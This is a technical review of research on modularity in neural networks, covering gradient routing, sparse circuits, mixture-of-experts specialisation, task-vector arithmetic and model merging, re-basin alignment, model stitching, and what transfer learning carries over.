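Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses an image of a handwritten digit into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstructs it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty that keeps the code small. To test the separation, they trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for all the lower digits. Kingetsu and colleagues' single-class modules lacked this kind of recovery test.

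Without gradient routing, the digits share most of their features. A network trained on only five of the digits can reconstruct the other five with little error. Gradient routing therefore created the division between low and high digits rather than finding one that already existed.

Cloud and colleagues tried to isolate what a language model with 28 million parameters learned from children's stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, which made up a fifth of the training data. They used a method called gradient routing, adding neurons to the model and directing learning from these stories to them. After training, they deleted those neurons and briefly retrained the model on the other stories. They then trained it on 64 forest stories to see how easily the ability came back. Leaving the labelled forest stories out of training worked better than gradient routing when every forest story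 had a label, but worse when some labels were missing. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers had routed.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage when labels are missing to "absorption". Training on routed examples creates features in the chosen region that also help with similar, unlabelled examples. Because the model already does well on those examples, training on them does less to build the same features elsewhere. When the researchers routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with that dimension too.

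Absorption also means that the labels don't fully determine what a region contains. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology in a larger model, with 700 million parameters. Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general educational text. Absorption may be part of the reason the damage wasn't confined to virology. After 32 steps of retraining on general text and a short attempt to restore the virology, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text but only 0.03 above it on general text, so the model's knowledge of virology was harder to restore than its general ability.

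Later work refines the method. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a better trade-off than data filtering when removing biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds small removable modules to a large core in each feedforward block, and the data's label determines which module learns from it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends gradient routing to models with 32 billion parameters. Its routed modules are adapters on a frozen pretrained model, so it separates only what the model learns in further training.

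### Removing most of the connections

Gradient routing requires someone to choose the parts beforehand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) leaves that choice to training and restricts the number of connections instead. After each training step, only the largest weights in each matrix are kept and the others are set to zero, which leaves about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many computations.

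Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they used a learned mask to find the smallest circuit that could do the task with the rest of the model frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without this restriction) that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit made the model much worse at that circuit's task.

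The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head copies the result to the end of the string. But the circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so 32 of these must have other functions or none. The tests show that the model needs this circuit for the task, but not that removing it would leave other abilities unharmed. On harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several neurons that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

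Sparse models might still reveal something about ordinary, dense ones. Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to misjudge the depth, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. They may use a similar procedure, but the mistake is only indirect evidence of this.

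*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike the weights in dense models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. They doubt that such models will ever match the most capable models. Some of the extra computation comes from imperfect training, which leaves many neurons permanently inactive, and from software that isn't optimised for sparse weights. The estimate is therefore a poor measure of how much a network loses by sharing less.

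### Experts that specialise by topic

Mixture-of-experts models seem to have parts already. Each feedforward layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The evidence suggests that experts specialize in kinds of words rather than subjects. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) grouped tokens by the experts that an ordinary model used for them, and the groups were categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles.

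*RouterInterp* (2026) suggests instead that each expert serves many narrow "micro-domains" scattered across subjects. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that we should not expect routing to follow human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it. The disagreement about what experts specialise in is hard to settle because, as *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) points out, specialisation is difficult to measure on real text.

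Wang and colleagues added such an objective without labelling any topics. They assumed that a document usually stays within one field, so its tokens should use similar experts. For each document, the router averages its scores for each expert over all the tokens and uses the averages to select a pool of experts. It then selects eight experts from this pool for each token. The pool size varies at random during training so that the model learns to work with pools of different sizes.

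The researchers trained this model, called EMO, and an ordinary one with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. Both have 14 billion parameters and use about 1 billion of them for each token. For each field in a broad multiple-choice exam, the researchers then kept only the experts most relevant to it. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the ordinary model about 10. With an eighth left, they lost about 3 and 15 points. A more sophisticated way of choosing experts didn't solve the ordinary model's problem, so the researchers probably hadn't just overlooked the right ones. EMO's experts formed groups for subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics.

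Each group of experts relies on the same attention layers and on one expert that is always active, so no group is a complete model. The test also shows only that a group is enough for its own field. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off biomedical experts to prevent misuse, but that would require evidence that the remaining experts can't do the same work.

With all their experts available, the two models performed similarly:

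| Test (score) | Ordinary model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO is slightly worse than the ordinary model on four of the five, so modularity may reduce performance a little, though Wang and colleagues describe EMO as matching the ordinary model.

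### Experts trained apart

Training parts separately gives more control over what each one learns. An early design, the block-modular network, reuses parts of an existing network for a new task without reducing performance on the old one. These networks did as well as or better than networks trained from scratch while learning almost ten times fewer weights.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to organisations that can't share their data. Each organisation starts with the same public 7-billion-parameter model, copies its feedforward layers, and trains the copy on private data as a new expert alongside the original layers. The original feedforward layers and the attention layers stay frozen. Each expert also learns its own row of the router's weights, so one can add or withdraw an expert by adding or deleting its row.

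Experts trained apart can work together because they were all trained to work with the same frozen model. When Shi and colleagues trained the experts without the frozen model, the combined model's average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8. FlexOlmo thus avoids the problem that a component taken from one model may not fit the activations of another.

Withdrawing an expert removes every expert weight trained on its private data, but not necessarily the knowledge, because the public model may have learned the same things elsewhere. When Shi and colleagues withdrew the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. This was an easy test, because the public model alone already scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full combination. Mathematics would have been more informative, since the public model scored 8.2 and the combination 48.5.

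To measure how much separation lowers performance, Shi and colleagues compared a four-expert version of FlexOlmo with a model trained jointly on all the same data. The joint model averaged 51.5 and FlexOlmo 47.8, with the largest difference in programming (27.0 against 17.3). But the joint model used twice as much computation in training. A joint model trained with the same computation as FlexOlmo, on half the data, averaged 46.3.

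### Is separation merely unrewarded, or costly?

These results could mean that networks can learn separable parts but ordinary training doesn't reward them. They could also mean that forced separation discards the sharing that makes large models capable. EMO is the best evidence for the first explanation, since a modest change to the routing produced groups of experts organised by topic with little loss in performance. The evidence for the value of sharing is less direct. The digit experiment shows that features learned for some inputs are useful for others, and FlexOlmo's lower score in programming is consistent with experts learning less when they train apart. The extra computation could also explain some of that gap.

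How much a model loses by being separable probably depends on how much its parts still share. EMO's parts share attention layers and one expert, and FlexOlmo's share an entire public model. Both separate specialised knowledge but leave general language processing shared. Neither shows that the shared part could be divided with as little loss.

The models are also too weak to show what would happen in much more capable ones. Even with all their experts available, EMO and its ordinary counterpart solve fewer than 15% of the school mathematics problems, so these scores provide little evidence about whether separation would harm long chains of reasoning that draw on several fields.

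## Can learned changes be added, subtracted or moved between models?

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce a labelled module, but anyone who has a model's weights from before and after can subtract one set from the other. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) called the difference a task vector and showed that it can be added to a model, subtracted from it or combined with other task vectors. Unlike routed modules or separate experts, a task vector needs no planning before training, but it is less clear what it contains.

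### Adding, negating and drawing analogies

The task vector for a task t is

τ_t = θ_t − θ_0

where θ_0 is the list of all the model's weights before fine-tuning and θ_t is the same list after fine-tuning on t. To apply a task vector, one adds a multiple of it to the weights:

θ_new = θ_0 + λτ

Adding one vector with λ = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model. Other uses usually produce weights that no training run has reached, so it isn't obvious that they should work. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing on held-out data.

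They first tried addition on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each of eight datasets, including cars, textures, satellite photographs, traffic signs and handwritten digits. Adding two of the task vectors to the original model gave a model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two fine-tuned copies. With all eight vectors, the best merged model kept 91.2%.

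Negation means subtracting a task vector from the original model to make it forget the task. In the largest CLIP model, this reduced average accuracy on the unwanted task from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size in each layer lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much but left accuracy on the unwanted task at 60.9%, so the direction of the task vector matters. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting vector from the original model reduced toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little change in how well the model predicted ordinary text.

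Subtracting a task vector from the fine-tuned model restores the original model. Negation instead subtracts it from the original, which moves the weights in the opposite direction to training. This could suppress a skill without deleting what the skill relies on, as in Michaud and colleagues' parity networks.

The third operation relies on an analogy of the form "A is to B as C is to D" and estimates the vector for D as

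τ_D = τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A)

Ilharco and colleagues built a model to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews without using any labelled Yelp reviews. They took the vector for judging Amazon reviews, added one for predicting Yelp text and subtracted one for predicting Amazon text. With T5-small, a small text model, accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 88.6% after training only on labelled Amazon reviews and 91.1% after training on labelled Yelp reviews. With T5-large, the three figures were 95.1%, 95.0% and 95.5%. The text-prediction vectors helped slightly, but most of the ability came from the vector for judging Amazon reviews.

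### A model with two weights

A very small model shows why some vectors combine and others don't. Its output is w1x1 + w2x2, and both weights start at 1.

Task A has the single input (1, 0) and the correct answer 3. The second number in the input is zero, so fine-tuning changes only the first weight, and the task vector is (2, 0). Task B has the input (0, 1) and the correct answer 4, so its vector is (0, 3). Task C has the input (1, 1) and the correct answer 0. Gradient descent changes both weights equally on this input, so the vector for C is (−1, −1).

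| Model | Weights | Output on A (correct: 3) | Output on B (correct: 4) | Output on C (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Original + A + B | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Original + A + C | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Trained on A and C together | (3, −3) | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The vectors for A and B combine perfectly, but those for A and C interfere with each other. Scaling the sum of A and C by λ doesn't help, because the weights become (1 + λ, 1 − λ) and the output on C's input is 2 for every λ. The weights in the last row solve both tasks, so the tasks are compatible. The vectors conflict only because each was trained separately, without the other task.

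### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call the favourable case weight disentanglement. Each vector changes the model's output only on its own task's inputs. If f(x; θ) is the output for input x with weights θ, the condition for two tasks is

f(x; θ_0 + α1τ1 + α2τ2) = f(x; θ_0 + α1τ1) for inputs x of task 1

and likewise for task 2. On inputs that belong to neither task, the output must stay as it was. The definition assumes that the tasks have no inputs in common.

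Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested how far a real model meets this condition. They counted how often adding the second vector changed the predicted class on the first task's images, and how often adding the first vector changed it on the second task's images. In the smallest CLIP model they tested, such changes were rare while both vectors were fairly weak. They became common once the researchers scaled the vectors beyond full strength, so the separation holds only near the original weights.

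A simple explanation would be that small changes to the weights have nearly linear effects on the output, so the effects just add up. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by replacing the network with its linear approximation around θ_0:

f_lin(x; θ_0 + τ) = f(x; θ_0) + τ · ∇f(x; θ_0)

With all eight vectors, average accuracy was 57.1% in the linear approximation and 71.4% in the real network, so the vectors also depend on nonlinear effects. But the vectors interfered less in the approximation. Fine-tuning the linear approximation from the start raised its merged accuracy to 76.5%. As with the group lasso in the parity networks, a change to training can make what a network learns easier to separate.

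Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained randomly initialised networks on the same eight tasks. The specialists averaged 48.5% accuracy, but adding all eight vectors to the shared random start gave 5.5%, hardly better than the untrained network's 5.3%. Training from scratch probably moves the weights much further than fine-tuning does, and this alone would cause some interference.

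Nobody has fully explained what pretraining contributes. Ilharco and colleagues noticed that the vectors for different tasks are usually almost perpendicular unless the tasks are similar, and speculated that this limits interference. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) traces disentanglement and perpendicular weight vectors to a common cause, and reports that a penalty encouraging perpendicular weights improves several merging methods.

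### What happens as more models join

The eight image tasks are a favourable case for adding vectors because their images are very different, such as satellite photographs and handwritten digits. Even so, adding all eight vectors preserved 88.8% of the specialists' accuracy in the largest model Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested, and only 76.5% in the smallest.

The loss can be much greater when the specialists are LoRA adapters. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) merged eight adapters trained on the same datasets for a vision model of the smallest size. Task arithmetic kept 63.7% of the specialists' accuracy on average, ranging from 41.2% on a dataset of house numbers to 97.5% on one of scenes. These percentages overstate how much of the adapters' learning survived the merge, because the original model could already do some of each task.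 The merged model's accuracy works out at about 51%. If the adapters started from the same CLIP model that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used, the original model's accuracy was 48.4% without any adapters.

Several methods are designed to reduce interference. TIES-Merging drops the smallest changes in each vector, chooses a sign for each weight and discards changes with the opposite sign. In the two-weight example, training on task A changes the first weight by 2, and training on task C changes it by −1. If the larger change decides the sign and we add what remains, the weights become (3, 0). The output for task A is now correct, but the output on C's input is 3, which is further from the correct answer than before. The method keeps A's change to the first weight and discards C's, whereas joint training finds weights that work for both tasks.

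Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested merging on models that nobody had selected for compatibility. For each of four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they merged random subsets of 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions and measured average accuracy on 16 general benchmarks. The table shows the change from the original models in percentage points.

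| Method | 2 models merged | 12 models merged |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with subspace boosting | −4.52 | +1.07 |
| TIES-Merging | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |

TSV-Merge keeps only the main directions of each vector and makes them perpendicular, and Iso-C gives every direction of the summed vector equal strength. Both had worked well on image models. Hitit and colleagues suggest that the methods need vectors from distinct, well-defined tasks, and that with a random mixture they push the weights too far from the original model's.

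They argue that plain task arithmetic did better because it in effect averages the vectors and so stays close to the original model. The individual fine-tuned versions scored 1.11 points below the original on average, so the merged model's small gain is real. But the benchmarks measured general ability and didn't test whether each version's speciality survived, so the gain doesn't show that the merged model has all twelve skills. Averaging twelve vectors also leaves each with a twelfth of its strength. The gain could come from harmful side effects cancelling out while changes common to many of the versions remain.

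Hitit and colleagues also report that merging beat the best single version for three of the four models. This claim needs checking, because their results list between 17% and 75% of the single versions as beating the supposed best one.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, reports more favourable results for selected models. It finds that merged models keep their original abilities most consistently when the models are similar in size, the tasks are related and the method limits interference. The definition of disentanglement may help explain why mixed language models are harder to merge. Photographs of cars and of textures are separate sets of inputs, but a model fine-tuned for medicine and one fine-tuned for politeness may receive the same question. If both kinds of fine-tuning change the answer, their vectors cannot be disentangled on that input. *Compositional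 Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) still describes why merging works as poorly understood.

### Equal positions need not correspond

All these experiments merge models that share a starting point. Adding two vectors means adding the numbers at each position, which makes sense only if that position has the same function in both models.

Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when both compute the same function. In the two-unit network from the first section, each hidden unit carries one input to the matching output. Swapping the units along with their weights doesn't change the function. But if we average the original and swapped weights, the input (1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0).

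A task vector fails in the same way. Suppose fine-tuning the original network doubles the first output by adding 1 to the weight from hidden unit 1 to output 1. In the swapped network, hidden unit 1 carries the second input. Adding the task vector to that network leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged and changes the output for (0, 1) to (1, 1).

Fine-tuned copies of one model usually avoid this problem because they inherit the same arrangement of units and tend to stay in the same region of good weights. Nothing makes networks that start from different random weights arrange their units in the same order. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) report in *Git Re-Basin* that ResNet50, a common image network, has about 10^55,109 equivalent orderings.

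Ainsworth and colleagues tried to undo these differences by reordering one network's units to match the other's. One of their methods pairs units with similar activations. Another uses only the weights and reorders units to bring the two networks' weights as close together as possible. Each layer's order affects the next layer, so finding the best order for the whole network is impractical. This second method instead improves one layer at a time until no further change helps, which takes seconds to minutes. A third method learns the reordering by training, and is slower but a little better.

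To test the match, they moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measured the loss along the way. If L(A) and L(B) are the two networks' losses, the barrier is

highest loss on the line − ½(L(A) + L(B))

After reordering, the barrier disappeared for networks trained on handwritten digits and for sufficiently wide networks trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it fell by 67%. Narrow networks and networks early in training still had barriers. The researchers also constructed two solutions to one problem that no reordering can connect, though ordinary training might never produce such a pair.

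The researchers then trained two networks on different, unbalanced portions of CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. On the full dataset, the merged network had a lower loss than either original but not a higher accuracy, and it did worse than a network trained on all the data. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) describes another weakness, which appears when merging more than two networks. The original algorithm aligns each network to the average of the others, but that average may not be a working network. Merging the networks in pairs avoids this problem.

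Reordering can only match units one to one, so it can't align a feature that one network represents with a single unit and another spreads over ten. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that more general linear relationships connect networks, which fits the evidence that casts doubt on treating single neurons as a network's parts.

### Carrying a task vector to a new base model

The same problem arises whenever a developer releases a new version of a base model and users want to keep what they added to the old one. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) reorders the task vector to fit the new model's units before adding it. When added at half strength or more, the reordered vector generalised considerably more reliably. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) instead uses the new model's gradients to filter out the parts of the vector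 that don't suit it. Computing those gradients requires some examples, so part of the new model's gain may come from the examples and not from the old vector.

When the two models have different widths, a layer's task vector is a matrix of the wrong shape for the receiving model, so one has to translate both the layer's inputs and its outputs. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) describes this problem and aims for a change with a similar effect on the receiving layer, without further fine-tuning. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) reports consistent improvements from moving vectors between CLIP models of different widths. It also tests a transfer from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large, but moves only the changes to the encoder, the half of the model that processes the input.

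These methods come closer than ordinary merging to making a learned change a portable part. However, they translate the vector into different numbers for the receiving model, and their success depends on how well the two models' internal features correspond.

### Joining two networks by their activations

Researchers can also pass activations from one network to another without changing either network's weights. In model stitching, a simple connecting layer feeds the output of one trained network's first layers into another's last layers. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) froze both networks and trained only the connecting layer. They measured the stitching penalty, which is how much higher the stitched network's error is than that of the network supplying the last layers.

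When two networks were trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, the first layers of one, up to any depth, could replace those of the other with a loss of up to about 3 percentage points in accuracy. On ImageNet, swaps between a network trained with labels and one trained without them lowered accuracy by up to about 5 points. Some swaps improved the receiving network, as when a weaker network was given the first layers of one trained on more data.

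The connecting layer was essentially a linear map, applied at each position in the image. Separately trained networks therefore seem to encode much of the same useful information in forms that a linear map can convert between. But stitching doesn't isolate any one skill, because it moves the entire first portion of a network.

The connecting layer may also do more than translate, because it is trained to produce right answers rather than to reproduce the activations that the receiving layers normally get. Between two layers with 512 channels each, it has 262,144 weights to adjust. Bansal and colleagues checked this by stitching in an untrained, random network. Performance was much worse, especially when they stitched at later layers, so the connecting layer could not make up for the missing training by itself. The control is weaker evidence for early layers, where the rest of the network,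 which is trained, can compensate for more.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found a more serious problem. In small image networks, they could connect a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another, and the combined network was still highly accurate, even though the two layers should be at very different stages of processing. They suggest that the connecting layer finds some other representation that happens to give similar results. A late layer has already computed most of the answer, so the connecting layer may only need to pass it on in any form that the remaining layers preserve.

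A stricter test would fit the connecting layer to the receiver's own activations, without using the correct answers. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) compares this direct matching with trained stitching. In *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2019) try to separate a layer's features into a component that two networks share and a remainder. They used the shared component to diagnose networks and to improve trained ones. They define consistency at several levels of "fuzziness", so how much two networks seem to share increases with the freedom allowed in translating between them.

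### Does a common subspace contain common parts?

Kaushik and colleagues make a much broader claim, that networks with the same architecture learn weights in nearly the same small subspace, whatever their task. They took the weights of one layer from many models, subtracted the average and found the few directions that account for most of the remaining variation. They then rebuilt each model from the average and its own mix of the shared directions, set by a coefficient for each direction.

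Five models outside a collection of about 500 vision transformers had an accuracy of 87.8% when expressed using 16 directions drawn from that collection, down from 91.3%. A new task can be learned by freezing the directions and training only the coefficients, which means training 10,000 numbers instead of 86 million. This reached 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.8% for full training, and 90.1% on a dataset of flowers, compared with 98.8%.

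Many of the models were fine-tuned from a common ancestor, which could explain part of the similarity. However, nine image networks trained separately from scratch still had 77.9% accuracy when rebuilt, down from 81.0%. In tests on language-model adapters, directions outside the subspace worked far worse. The accompanying theorem gives conditions for estimating a shared subspace accurately, but Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove that one exists in these networks.

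Even if the subspace is universal, it need not consist of shared parts. In the two-weight example, every task vector lies in the same plane, including the two that conflict. As with the hidden layer of the two-unit network, many different pairs of axes describe that plane equally well. Kaushik and colleagues found the directions along which the models vary most, and a task's coefficients along those directions distinguish it from other tasks. They haven't shown what any of the directions does.

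In the merging comparison on the eight image tasks, the shared subspace kept 83.5% of the specialists' accuracy, compared with 63.7% for task arithmetic. But the subspace method stores separate coefficients for each task and uses the right set for each test, while task arithmetic uses one set of weights for all eight. The subspace method stores the models compactly in a shared format without ever combining them, so they don't interfere with each other. Kaushik and colleagues say task arithmetic within the subspace is not straightforward.

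### A task vector records everything training changed

Any fine-tuning run yields a task vector by subtraction, no matter how many mechanisms it changed, whereas a parameter component must meet conditions such as being unnecessary on most inputs. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest CLIP model, average accuracy on the chosen tasks rose from 48.3% to 90.2%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 63.4% to 48.2%. Adding a task vector at full strength brings the loss on ImageNet along with the new skill.

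A task vector is therefore a reusable record of what training changed. It may contain a new mechanism, small adjustments to many old ones, or unwanted side effects, and successful reuse doesn't show which.

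## What does transfer learning carry over?

A task vector records what fine-tuning changed, but a fine-tuned network also inherits much from its earlier training, known as pretraining. Transfer learning depends on this inheritance. A pretrained network usually learns a new task faster, or ends up more accurate, than a network of the same design that starts from random weights. Pretraining may make the weights easier to train regardless of what the network has learned, so the gain alone doesn't confirm the popular explanation that the network reuses what it knows.

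### Three explanations for the same gain

The benefit could come from at least three sources:

- **Reused features:** the network already has detectors, such as ones for edges or fur, that the new task needs.
- **Weight statistics:** pretraining has given the weights in each layer a suitable average and spread.
- **An easier start:** training reaches a good solution quickly from the pretrained weights, even if few of the old features survive.

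Weight statistics, such as scale, matter because each layer can strengthen or weaken the signal passing through it. If five layers each make the signal ten times weaker, the output is 100,000 times weaker than the input, and the network will learn slowly. Engineers scale the random starting weights to avoid this, but pretraining may produce a better scale for each layer.

Researchers separate features from statistics by shuffling either a detector's weights or its input. Suppose a detector has weights (1, 1, −1, −1) and receives four pixels in a row. If the left half is bright and the right half dark, as in (5, 5, 0, 0), the output is 10. Shuffling the weights to (1, −1, 1, −1) removes the feature and reduces the output to 0, but keeps the weights' average and spread. Shuffling the pixels to (5, 0, 5, 0) and keeping the original weights also gives 0, although the image contains the same pixel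 values.

Researchers have no equally clean control for testing whether pretrained weights help by giving training an easier start. They compare how fast networks learn with how well they eventually perform, and check whether the networks reach similar solutions. The easier-start explanation also overlaps with feature reuse, because useful features and well-scaled weights both make training easier.

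### Scrambled images

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 image network that had been pretrained on ImageNet. They used four training sets of 50,000 images each: photographs, clip art and quick hand drawings, each showing objects from 345 classes, and chest X-rays with signs of five conditions. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network from random weights.

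The pretrained networks learned faster and did better on all four datasets. On clip art, for example, accuracy was 74.3% with pretraining and 57.9% without. The gain was largest for photographs, which look most like ImageNet, as one would expect if the network reuses features. But pretraining also helped with X-rays and hand drawings, which look very different from ImageNet's photographs.

Neyshabur and colleagues then cut the images of the new tasks into square blocks and rearranged the blocks at random. Large blocks leave an ear or a wheel intact, while one-pixel blocks leave no shapes. In the most extreme version, the red, green and blue values also moved separately, so only the collection of pixel values stayed the same.

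Pretrained and randomly initialised networks both became less accurate as the shuffled blocks got smaller. The relative advantage of pretraining also shrank on photographs and clip art, so part of it must have come from visible structure, but it did not shrink on hand drawings. Pretrained networks learned their training images at a fairly steady speed whatever the block size, while randomly initialised networks slowed drastically. Speed here means accuracy on the training images, so it may partly reflect how easily a network memorises them. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to low-level statistics of the data. The shuffling shows that this benefit does not depend on recognisable shapes, but it doesn't separate the effect of image statistics from that of the scale of the pretrained weights.

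The researchers also fine-tuned from copies of the network saved at different points in pretraining. The gain in speed began to level off after about 10 passes through ImageNet. Final accuracy on hand drawings levelled off at about the same point, but on photographs and clip art it kept rising until about 60 passes. Short pretraining therefore provides much of the gain in speed, while longer pretraining improves final accuracy on images that resemble ImageNet's. This difference suggests that more than one thing carries over.

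### One basin

Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained network in two separate random runs and found that the loss did not rise along the straight line between the two resulting sets of weights. Some networks along the line were slightly better than those at either end. When two networks were trained from random weights, the loss rose clearly along the line between them, even if both had started from the same random weights, so a shared starting point is not enough to prevent the rise.

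The researchers conclude that fine-tuned networks lie in one "basin" of the loss. By their definition, the loss is nearly constant throughout a basin and rises just outside it. A basin must also be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For two networks fine-tuned on photographs, the test error in the basin averaged 21.1%, with an average deviation of at most 0.4 percentage points. The researchers measured the basin only along the line through the two solutions, so they don't know how far it extends in other directions.

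Networks fine-tuned on different kinds of images seemed to share a basin too. For example, performance rose partway between the weights of a network trained on clip art and those of one trained on photographs, whereas a barrier would have made it dip. This may help explain why task vectors from the same pretrained model can be added together.

The weights of the fine-tuned networks were also close together. On clip art, the distance between two fine-tuned networks was 178, compared with 822 for two networks trained from random weights. On X-rays, the distances were much closer to each other, at 200 for the fine-tuned pair and 255 for the pair trained from random weights. The researchers also compared the networks' activations, using a similarity score that is 1 for equivalent representations. In the first layer, two fine-tuned X-ray networks scored 0.67, and two trained from random weights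 scored 0.002. In the last group of layers, the scores were only 0.16 and 0.04, so fine-tuning had changed the later layers more.

Neyshabur and colleagues also report that fine-tuned networks make similar mistakes, but their figures for clip art only weakly support this. In a pair of fine-tuned networks, 1,203 images were misclassified by only one network, compared with 1,631 in a pair trained from random weights. However, the fine-tuned pair made fewer mistakes in total. Of the images that at least one network got wrong, the share that only one got wrong was 28% for the fine-tuned pair and 23% for the other pair.

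The shared basin shows that pretraining largely determines where fine-tuning ends up, but not which features the solutions share or whether those features cause the better performance. A basin is a region of weight space, and all the networks in it may have inherited both useful detectors and a convenient arrangement of units.

### Weights or only their statistics?

Raghu and colleagues argued in 2019 that pretraining on ImageNet helps with medical images mainly through the scale of the weights. Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, tested this on five datasets and four network designs. They compared three starting points: the pretrained weights, random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as the pretrained ones, and ordinary random weights.

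The table shows results for two of the designs. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, built on the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern may appear anywhere in an image. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, which has to learn more of this from data. Higher scores are better, but scores can be compared only within a dataset, because the measure differs between datasets.

| Dataset (number of images) | Network | Random start | Statistics only | Pretrained weights |
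|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease (3,662) | DeiT-S | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Mammograms (10,239) | DeiT-S | 0.907 | 0.895 | 0.949 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.957 |
| Skin lesions (25,333) | DeiT-S | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| Chest X-rays (224,316) | DeiT-S | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
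| Lymph nodes (327,680) | DeiT-S | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

The pretrained weights did best in all 20 combinations of dataset and network design. In nine of them, transferring only the statistics did worse than an ordinary random start. For DeiT-S on an eye disease dataset, the statistics accounted for only about 18% of the gain from transfer. Transfer helped most on small datasets, on images that resembled ImageNet, and in networks with fewer built-in assumptions.

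Matsoukas and colleagues accept the earlier explanation for convolutional networks trained on large, unfamiliar datasets, where transfer helps little anyway. Even there, the evidence is mixed. For ResNet50 on lymph nodes, the statistics accounted for nearly all of the 0.012 gain, but repeated runs varied by almost as much. On chest X-rays, the statistics accounted for none of the gain.

The difference between pretrained weights and matching statistics includes everything that depends on the exact arrangement of the weights. That includes features, but it may also include an easier starting point for training. To look for features more directly, Matsoukas and colleagues gave some of the first layers their pretrained weights and the rest only the statistics. In DeiT-S, most of the benefit came from the early layers, and a version with only the first five of its twelve blocks did about as well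 as the full network. In convolutional networks trained on small datasets, every layer contributed a little.

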